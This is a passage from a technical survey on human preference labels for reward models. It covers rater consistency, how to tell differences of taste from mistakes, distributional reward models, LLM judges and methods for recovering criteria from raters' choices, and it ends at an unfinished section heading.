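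Suppose a rater clearly prefers A to D and slightly prefers A to B. If the gaps are 2 for the clear preference and 0.5 for the slight one, the order has a probability of 46%. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 14%, so training pushes the clear preference towards the larger gap. The imaginary comparison keeps the gaps positive, because a comparison with a negative gap would rank below it. With only one real comparison in the list, the probability is e^*s* / (e^*s* + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

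Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset with four raters per pair. Agreement between raters was the most useful sign of preference strength. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Raters' own statements of how strong their preferences were added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time did not help, perhaps because raters also had to spend time explaining their choices.

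Agreement among raters is a risky measure of how strong a preference is when the question is one of style. ResponseRank treats a 3–1 vote as a weaker preference than a 4–0 vote. But all four raters in a 3–1 vote may feel strongly, three preferring a short answer and the fourth a long one.

### What raters read before they choose

Raters can judge only what they have read, whatever the method. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text on the screen, so raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. The software recorded which words each rater uncovered and for how long. Three hundred people judged 1,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, with three raters for each pair.

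Raters often stopped before the end, especially in the response they later rejected. They skipped about 22 words in rejected responses and 16 in chosen ones, even though the rejected responses were slightly shorter on average. The researchers suspect that people recognise a weaker answer early and stop reading. Some responses may also have lost because their best points came last. C's best points, about violet light and sunsets, come in its final sentences, so someone who stops halfway would see a longer version of A with more numbers.

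Raters re-read something in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something. Those who disagreed were more likely to read slowly and to go back and forth between the two responses, which may be signs of indecision. Both groups read about the same share of the words, so skipping text did not clearly make judgements worse.

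Blurred text is unnatural to read, and some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. They may have skipped more than they would on a normal screen. Still, a developer who compares long answers with short ones should check whether raters reached the end of the long ones. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking a comprehension question about the last part of the answer.

### Why some items need repeating

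Suppose 60% of votes go to the short answer and 40% to the long one. This could happen because 60% of raters always want a short answer and the other 40% always want a long one. It could also happen if no rater has a settled preference and each picks the short answer at random 60% of the time.

If 60% of judgements favour the short answer and 40% favour the long one, the developer can't tell from agreement between raters whether people have different stable preferences or each person's choice varies. In either case, two raters both choose the short answer with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose the long one with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. Hiring more raters will not change that. To distinguish the two cases, the developer has to show the same people the same pair again.

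| Raters | Two raters agree | A rater agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always pick short, 40% always pick long | 52% | 100% |
| Everyone picks short 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| Half pick short 90% of the time, half 30% | 52% | 70% |

The mixed case in the bottom row is probably the most realistic. If *p* is a rater's probability of choosing the short answer, raters agree with themselves more often, on average, than two raters agree with each other, by exactly twice the variance of *p* across raters. In the mixed case, *p* is 0.9 or 0.3, so its variance is 0.09 and the difference is 18 percentage points. Repeating items therefore shows how much raters' tastes differ, apart from random variation in their choices.

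The calculation assumes that raters decide afresh each time. A rater who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make their preference look more stable than it is.

### How steady real choices are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a test of whether people repeat their own judgements. Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". How strongly people say they prefer a response may therefore be a rough guide to how reliable their judgement is, though the sample is so small that the difference could be chance. One response in each pair drew on the chatbot's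 memories of the user and the other did not, so the study doesn't show how consistently people judge length or tone.

People may not notice when someone reverses their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each judged 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices. Four times for each person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it contained errors.

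The result is a reason to doubt written explanations more than choices. The page showed only one response, so participants couldn't compare it with the one they had picked. Someone who forgets a choice may also still make the same one again. The pairs were also ordinary chatbot responses, which differed in content as well as style.

Unreliable labels are hard to spot later. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a training set at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Which labels were wrong mattered more. Swapping 30% of the labels did little harm when they belonged to the clearest pairs, but nearly destroyed the model's ability to tell good responses from bad when they belonged to the closest pairs. Raters are also most likely to change their minds about close pairs, so a developer has good reason to check for unreliable labels while collecting the data.

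### Checks to build in

The simplest check on position bias is to randomise which side each response appears on. If the short answer is always on the left, a rater who always clicks left will appear to prefer short answers. De Langis and colleagues randomised the sides and found no overall bias towards either one, but an individual rater may still favour one side, and randomising takes almost no effort.

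Repeated items need more planning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. They estimate that 500 repeats in a job of 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats to assess an individual rater. Even with 20 repeats, someone who guesses between two responses will match at least 14 of their earlier answers about 6% of the time. Many crowd workers judge too few pairs to be assessed individually (those in the reading study judged ten each), so a developer can only pool their repeats and estimate how consistent the group is.

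Some of the repeats should reverse the order of the responses, so that a rater who always clicks left will contradict themselves on every reversed pair. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two responses were, used reversed repeats along with pairs of identical responses. Raters gave the identical pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases, so they were clearly paying attention. Yet they repeated their exact overall similarity rating in only 16 of 24 cases, so inattention is not the only reason people change their answers.

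Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on its phrasing. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" should get the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues warn against pairs such as "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the longer version adds a criterion. To check a preference for brevity, a developer could ask some raters which response they prefer and others which they would rather receive.

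After collecting judgements, the developer has to decide how to treat raters who answer inconsistently. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how people want robots to behave, repeated 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant and gave more weight to participants who answered more consistently. This reduces noise, but it also gives people with firm opinions more influence, even though a survey of preferences should reflect people who don't much mind how long an answer is too.

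### Whether there was a preference to record

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers too readily assume a rater's answer reflects a preference. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no preference and answers only because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form a different one tomorrow.
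- **Measurement artefact:** the rater misread the response or misunderstood the scale.
- **Genuine preference:** the rater has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one.

A rater who chooses a short response over a long one might dislike long answers in general, not care about length, be in a hurry that morning or have clicked the wrong button. Ordinary training treats all of these choices alike. Ghafouri and colleagues would train mainly on genuine preferences. They would discard or give less weight to non-attitudes (choices by raters with no real preference), ask better questions where raters form their preferences while answering, and fix the task where it causes errors.

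To tell these apart, they look for consistency over time, across wordings, when the order changes, and between different items that involve the same value. If the value is brevity, the last check would be whether someone who wants a short answer about the sky also wants one about the tides.

They first tested consistency over time on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Among 683 candidates, they found 136 pairs (20%) of similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. Neither figure measures inconsistency alone. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, so in the others the rater may have liked one response better.

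The researchers then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical by hand. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

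These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The labels also involve guesswork. The researchers classed every case about greetings and thanks as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about such exchanges, so they would have put someone who had grown tired of the same greeting in that group too.

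For wording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about its boron levels. On average, raters scored the first request 15 points higher, so they may have seen a difference that the researchers missed.

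In the paper, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. They did not use repeated items, so a high value may mean that someone answers erratically or that they can tell a mild prompt from a severe one on the same subject.

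The details of the test also make the figure hard to interpret. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. In an appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts would probably change with any half of the raters, and a comparison with random halves would show how many.

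The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The paper describes this gap as the effect of filtering on the average rating, but removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about half as much. Still, a gap of that size suggests that inconsistent raters also judge harm differently, so removing them could change the result as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

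Their evidence concerns harm, values and general ratings of conversations, so applying it to style is an inference. People's judgements may be steadier for length, which they can see at a glance and have strong habits about, and less steady for details such as contractions, which few have thought about. To find out, a developer would need to repeat pairs that differ only in style.

Even perfectly consistent raters may interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who takes it to mean informative might always choose C over A, while one who takes it to mean quick to use might always choose A, regardless of the order of the responses or the wording of the question. Both would pass every consistency check, so the developer has to ask them what they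 think the word means.

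## Telling differences of taste from mistakes

When three raters choose the one-sentence sky reply A and a fourth chooses the full explanation C, the fourth may have different tastes or may have made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how often raters disagree like this, why they do, and whether reward models and LLM judges can detect such disagreements.

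### How often raters divide

Datasets with several raters per pair usually include only one combined label for each pair, which hides any disagreement. Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels for two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also restored the items on which raters disagreed most, which the standard version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
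| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Choose a response or mark a tie, and call the preference slight or significant | Score each response separately on a five-point scale |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

HelpSteer2 had raters score responses rather than choose between them, so it inferred preferences from the difference between two responses' scores. It treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

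A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had marked a tie or only a slight preference. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, used a looser definition that counted opposite choices of any strength, and found a higher figure, 46% of MultiPref pairs. Strong opposing preferences are rarer. Of 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues kept for testing, 178 diverged, and in 74 of these each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

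Weighted kappa penalises disagreements more heavily the further apart the two answers are on the scale. Both values are low, but a low kappa can have more than one cause. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that such measures do not distinguish disagreement caused by ambiguous items from disagreement caused by unreliable people. Kappa also cannot separate settled differences of taste from guesswork.

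### What divides them

Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of the divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
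| Prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answer against refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so a typical disagreement had one or two causes. Refusals are a more common cause in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests.

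Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response took 356 words to list factors to consider, from style to personal preference. The other took 53 words and began by saying that it depends on the person's preference. Someone with no idea what to buy may want the list, but someone already in the shop may not. Earlier research had found that raters favour long responses on average, but many may still prefer short ones. The necklace pair also shows how causes overlap, because the long response is a numbered list and a rater who rejected it may have objected to the list rather than the length.

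People can disagree about format even when both responses are heavily formatted. For example, two responses explained how Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots differ. One was organised by spiciness, broth and dipping sauce, while the other had a section for each city. The first makes the two dishes easier to compare, and the second makes it easier to read about one of them. A developer who only counted headings and bullet points would miss this difference.

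Complexity concerns how much a reader must already know to follow the response. A user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One response brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other described the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A rater choosing between them has to guess what the user already knows, as with the sky replies A and C.

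Aesthetic taste matters most in creative writing. A user asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One response began with a "mumbling pot" and the other with a "kitchen-bramble". Both are inventive, so an instruction to choose the more creative response would not settle which one to pick. The list has no separate category for formality, so it doesn't show how often people disagree about it.

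The percentages are rough. Even with 100 pairs, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is larger than the gap between the datasets on verbosity. The three coders also agreed only moderately. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

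Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and ambiguous prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, takes this to mean that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25%. That goes further than the evidence allows, because the error category mainly covers faults in the responses. In one example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a mathematical group. One response named an algorithm usually used for factoring, and the other named a method for listing prime numbers. Raters who couldn't spot these faults had little except style to judge by.

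The list has no category for careless votes, and it would be hard to add one. The researchers assigned causes by studying the pairs, without collecting anything new from the raters, and the text of a pair doesn't show whether a rater misclicked. If a rater chose the 356-word necklace response by accident, the disagreement would still look like one about verbosity.

### How ordinary reward models score divided pairs

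For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's individual label. If raters split evenly on a pair, the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred should be close to 50%.

| MultiPref test pairs | Average probability, majority labels | Average probability, all labels |
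|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most raters marked a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Diverging preferences | 80% | 66% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones. Training on all the labels lowered confidence on both kinds of pairs but did not help distinguish them. On HelpSteer2, the majority-label model was slightly less confident about divided pairs, at 72% compared with 75% for agreed ones.

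Both versions gave ties a lower probability. Tied responses are probably similar, while responses that divide people often differ in obvious ways, such as when one has 356 words and the other has 53. The models may have learned to put a large gap between responses that look very different, whether or not people agree on which is better.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap between scores could show that raters were divided. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen agreed one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, so a small gap did not help identify divided pairs. Two larger public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.494 and 0.400.

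Training on such scores rewards a language model as much for giving the answer one group prefers on the necklace question as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of opinions about a response instead of a single score. Theirs works as follows:

1. For each response, the model predicts an average reward, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which describes how much raters' opinions vary. The variance is σ².
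2. To compare A with C, it treats the difference between their rewards as a bell curve. The curve's centre is μA − μC and its variance is σA² + σC² − 2ρσAσC. The correlation ρ allows for people giving similar responses similar rewards. During training, the researchers set it according to the share of raters who marked a tie.
3. It divides the possible differences into bands. A difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 a slight preference, and a larger one a significant preference.
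4. The area under the curve in each band is the predicted share of raters who would give that answer. Training adjusts μ and σ to bring the predicted shares closer to the real ones.
5. To detect division, the researchers calculate |μA − μC| − λ(σA + σC), where λ is a weight chosen on separate data. A low value suggests that raters will disagree.

Suppose A and C have the same average reward, and ρ is 0. If σ is 0.3 for both, the model predicts that 76% of raters will mark a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If σ is 1.5 for both, it predicts that 19% will mark a tie and 48% will have a significant preference, split evenly between A and C. The Bradley–Terry formula would give A and C equal scores in both cases.

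| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-class model | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model gave the higher score to the response a rater chose as often as the ordinary model did, and it was better at detecting when raters disagreed. The earlier mean-and-variance model, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, did worse on both measures. The five-class model predicts what share of raters will give a response each of the five possible scores. It flags responses likely to get both the lowest and the highest scores, but it needs ratings of single responses, which only HelpSteer2 has.

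An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. If 390 of 1,000 pairs are divided, a random pick of 200 would include about 78 of them. The 200 pairs the detector scores as most likely to be divided would include about 106, assuming its scores for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width. Nearly half of the pairs it flagged would be false alarms, and it would miss most of the divided pairs. A developer could reasonably use it to decide which pairs to show to more raters, but shouldn't delete or relabel pairs because of it.

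Zhang and colleagues used their five-class model in a similar way, to shortlist prompts from WildBench, a test built from real requests to chatbots. They averaged the model's predictions over responses from five leading models, then read the 50 highest-scoring prompts themselves. For 21 of these, some models had answered and others had refused, and eight were ambiguous.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that a record of which response won cannot determine both μ and σ, because doubling every μ and σ would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The bands in Zhang and colleagues' model reduce this problem, because doubling would move some slight preferences into the significant band. Fang and colleagues instead add two labels to each response, for whether it clears a low bar and a high bar for quality. If the bars are at 0 and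 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, then μ and σ must both be about 1.

A model trained on MultiPref with these labels scored up to 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same kind of model without them. The labels came from an existing reward model or an LLM judge, so some of the gain may be due to a stronger model's knowledge. A higher RewardBench score also doesn't show that the model is better at finding divided pairs.

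A mean and a variance describe a single peak, so they can't show whether raters split into two groups or are spread evenly. Wang and colleagues, who made the 46% count, trained a reward model that can predict a distribution with several peaks. It refines random noise into a score and repeats this to build up the distribution. On HelpSteer2, it predicted separate clusters of helpfulness scores for 63% of responses that had received both low and high ratings. But it also did so for 38% of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, so predicted clusters are weak evidence that raters split into groups.

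### LLM judges also name a winner

Zhang and colleagues gave the same kinds of pairs to an LLM judge, using a standard prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often, in 57.3% of divided pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. When some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, it picked a winner in 76.0% of MultiPref pairs and 65.0% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

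The researchers argue that a judge should call a tie when people disagree about which of two responses is better. That would be fairer to both camps, but a developer couldn't tell from a tie whether people were indifferent or sharply divided. The developer would learn more by asking the judge what share of people would choose each response, and checking its estimates against real votes.

The judge also favoured particular ways of handling difficult requests. On divided pairs where one response answered and the other refused, it chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When a prompt was ambiguous, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several meanings and 6.94 to responses that asked what the user meant. A developer's chatbot would therefore lose points for asking for clarification, even though many users might prefer that.

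### How much could be carelessness

Frequent split votes don't prove that tastes differ. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If MultiPref's raters all had the same preferences but contradicted themselves that often on a two-way choice, they would be voting against their own preferences about 15% of the time. Four such raters would be unanimous on 53% of pairs and split on the other 47%.

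Wang and colleagues found almost exactly that share in MultiPref. The match may be a coincidence, since the 25% comes from other tasks and MultiPref's raters could also mark ties. Even so, inconsistency alone could produce about as many split votes as the dataset contains.

Telling differences of taste from mistakes requires other evidence. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which follows a pattern that a model could learn, from random variation, which doesn't. A rater who picks the longer answer to questions about necklaces, hot pots and the sky shows a pattern, while one who picks the longer answer about necklaces by misclicking probably won't make the same mistake on the other questions. Ambiguous prompts and vague instructions can also cause systematic variation, because people settle on different readings.

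The survey groups models of disagreement into three families:

- Latent-truth models assume that each item has one correct label and estimate how reliably each rater finds it.
- Task-based models give each rater a separate predictor on top of a shared model.
- Embedding-based models represent each rater as a list of numbers, which makes it practical to include thousands of people who each judged only a few items.

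Latent-truth models usually treat disagreement as error, while the other two families are designed to learn from it. Few models in any family represent how ambiguous an item is or how the task is designed, although ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied a latent-truth model to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their method estimates the true preference for each pair of responses, uses those estimates to judge each rater's reliability, and then revises the estimates, repeating the process until the results settle. It drops pairs that it classifies as ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. It classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary vote-counting. On Arena-Hard,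 a test of difficult requests, a small Llama model trained on the resulting data had a win rate of 46.6%, compared with 43.7% for one trained on ordinary labels. With a Qwen model and the same training method, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The gains suggest that removing contested pairs can help training, but they don't show that the minority votes were mistakes. Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, which may favor the responses the majority prefers. The method can also misinterpret a minority taste. If one rater always picks the long answer while three others pick the short one, the method could learn to treat that rater's vote for a long answer as evidence that the short one is better. Huang and colleagues describe the "true" preference as a statistical summary of the votes, and do not claim that every pair has one objectively correct answer.

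There is also some direct evidence of systematic variation. For *VariErr NLI*, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four people labelled 500 items, gave a reason for each label, and then judged whether the labels and reasons were valid. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed variation of this kind and found that certain pairs of people consistently agreed or clashed in their interpretations, which random slips would not produce. If people differ systematically on a question of logic, they very likely do on questions of style too.

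Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In MultiPref, raters agreed completely about harmlessness on 87% of pairs. General inattention should have affected these judgments too, but they were probably easy, since most pairs likely contain two harmless responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers reflect neither settled tastes nor mistakes. They argue that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. The analyses of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 include no repeated items, so they can't show what share of split votes reflects settled tastes.

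### Sorting a batch of disagreements

A developer who has kept each rater's individual votes can sort most disagreements in six steps. The cheapest checks come first.

1. Set aside pairs on which every preference is slight. In HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether the votes of raters who agreed with one another predicted the vote of one more rater. They did so better when the preferences were stronger, so slight ones are more likely to be noise.
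2. Ask someone who knows the subject to check both responses for errors. If one contains a serious error that some raters missed, their votes don't show that they like its style.
3. Look for a second reading of the prompt. One HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", meaning a type of database. One response described the server's qualities, and the other began to act as one. Raters can say which reading they had in mind.
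4. Repeat the remaining pairs with the same raters to find slips and weak preferences.
5. Note how the responses differ, for example in length or format, and look at each rater's choices on other pairs that differ in the same way.
6. Ask raters on both sides for a one-sentence reason, and ask other people whether the reason is valid, as in *VariErr NLI* (2024).

Step 5 needs a fair number of pairs. Suppose a rater chose the longer response in 16 out of 20. Someone who chose at random would do that less than 1% of the time, but in a pool of 200 raters, one or two such records would turn up by chance. Or the longer responses may have been better, so the developer should compare the rater with others who judged the same pairs.

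Whether a reason is valid in step 6 depends partly on the instructions. "A doesn't say why the sky is blue" is a mistake under any instructions, because A does say why. "C also explains sunsets" is a valid reason if raters were free to use their own criteria, but a mistake if they were told to choose the shorter reply that contains the two required facts.

When a rater has cast too few votes to establish a personal pattern, the rater's background may help tell taste from mistakes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On artificial data, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. Background may be less useful for style, since Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging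 whether words are similar. A rater's past choices about length are therefore probably a better guide than age or gender.

Even when a disagreement is clearly one of taste, four votes give little information about how many people are on each side. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated share as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share and m is the number of raters. If people are evenly divided, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four raters and 10 points with 25. A 3–1 vote for A could therefore easily come from an even split. Extra raters are worth paying for when the developer needs to know the size of each group, such as when deciding whether to train one reward model or several.

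Some votes will remain unexplained, especially those from people who judged only a few pairs and can't be asked again. The developer should record these votes as unexplained, because counting them all as taste would exaggerate how much people's preferences differ, and counting them all as errors would hide preferences that only a minority holds.

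## Recovering written criteria from people's choices

Most preference datasets record which response the rater chose but not why. The raters may have had no instructions, or unpublished ones, and it is usually too late to ask them. Researchers have therefore tried to infer a short list of criteria that would explain the choices.

### Letting a model guess the principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, did the reverse, starting with people's choices between responses and looking for a constitution that would reproduce them.

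1. A language model reads a pair, sees which response won and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. The principles that match the most choices, after subtracting the ones they contradict, make up the constitution.

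Language models already agree with many of the preferences in ordinary datasets, which makes it hard to tell whether a constitution, or list of principles, has helped. To avoid this problem, the researchers reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs, each judged by four people. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With one derived from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. In a larger test, which used 324 pairs to derive the constitution and 324 to test it, the constitution raised agreement from 34% to 61%. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the method also depends on using a judge that can follow the principles.

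The method can suggest why groups differ. In PRISM, the dataset of people's chatbot ratings, raters born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, and raters born in another ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. Constitutions for the first group favoured concise answers, while those for the second often favoured more detail. The researchers had only 30 pairs for the first group and 80 for the second, too few to test the constitutions on new pairs. Several constitutions may also fit the same choices equally well. Findeis and colleagues don't claim that raters had any of these principles in mind.

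### Finding how the responses differ

A model that guesses at principles may miss some of them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first looked for recurring differences between the responses, without using the votes.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a numerical record of how the two responses differ, but nobody can read it.
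2. A sparse autoencoder breaks this record into simpler parts. It is a small neural network that has to rebuild the 1,536 numbers from just 32, of which only about four can be other than zero for a typical pair. With so few to work with, it does best if each number stands for a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as lists against paragraphs. These 32 numbers are the features. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality.
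3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses. A second model then uses the description to mark which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features pass, on average.
4. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning when length is held constant.

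The regression uses this formula:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here *z* is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for a general lean towards one side. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the scores written out as a sum. Suppose the feature is formality, β is 0.5 and α is 0. If A and B are equally long and A is one standard deviation more formal, A has a 62% chance of winning. If A is also longer, γℓ accounts for the advantage expected from length alone.

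Movva and colleagues distinguish between the measurable and expressed preferences that this procedure reveals. A **measurable preference** is a quality that differs between paired responses in a dataset, so that people's choices could show whether they like it. An **expressed preference** is a quality that predicts those choices. For example, formality is a measurable preference in a dataset that pairs the formal sky reply A with the informal F, and it is an expressed preference if people tend to choose one over the other.

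Two datasets with the same instructions to raters can measure different preferences. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with "diverse values", so the responses differ mainly in content. A developer interested in tone would learn more from PRISM. Since the first three steps don't use votes, the developer could check how the responses differ before paying raters.

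A quality can also differ measurably between responses without predicting which one people choose. *PReMISE* (2026), which describes a method for building rubrics, gives the example of brevity. Many pairs may differ in length, but the shorter response may win only about half of them. The method drops such criteria because they are weak predictors. That makes sense for predicting the average vote, but it would hide an even split between raters who want short answers and raters who want long ones.

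### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how well the features could predict people's choices by comparing them with ordinary reward models trained on the same data. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward models' improvement over chance. The share was 93% on Arena, 77% on PRISM and 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

The 67% is a share of what a reward model can predict, which is much less than everything that influences a choice. The reward models averaged an AUROC of 0.766 and the features averaged 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

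Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, but the method did not use these explanations. An LLM judge found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. A perfect match would be too much to expect, given the doubts about written explanations.

The researchers also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI. On each of five datasets, they took the top ten features from their method and the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, then tested which ones predicted choices after accounting for length and the other features or principles. 43 of their 50 features did, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering directly and with specifics, and none captured Arena voters' liking for headings and lists. But 21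 of the principles still helped predict choices when both sets were in one regression, so a developer could reasonably use both methods.

### What predicted a win

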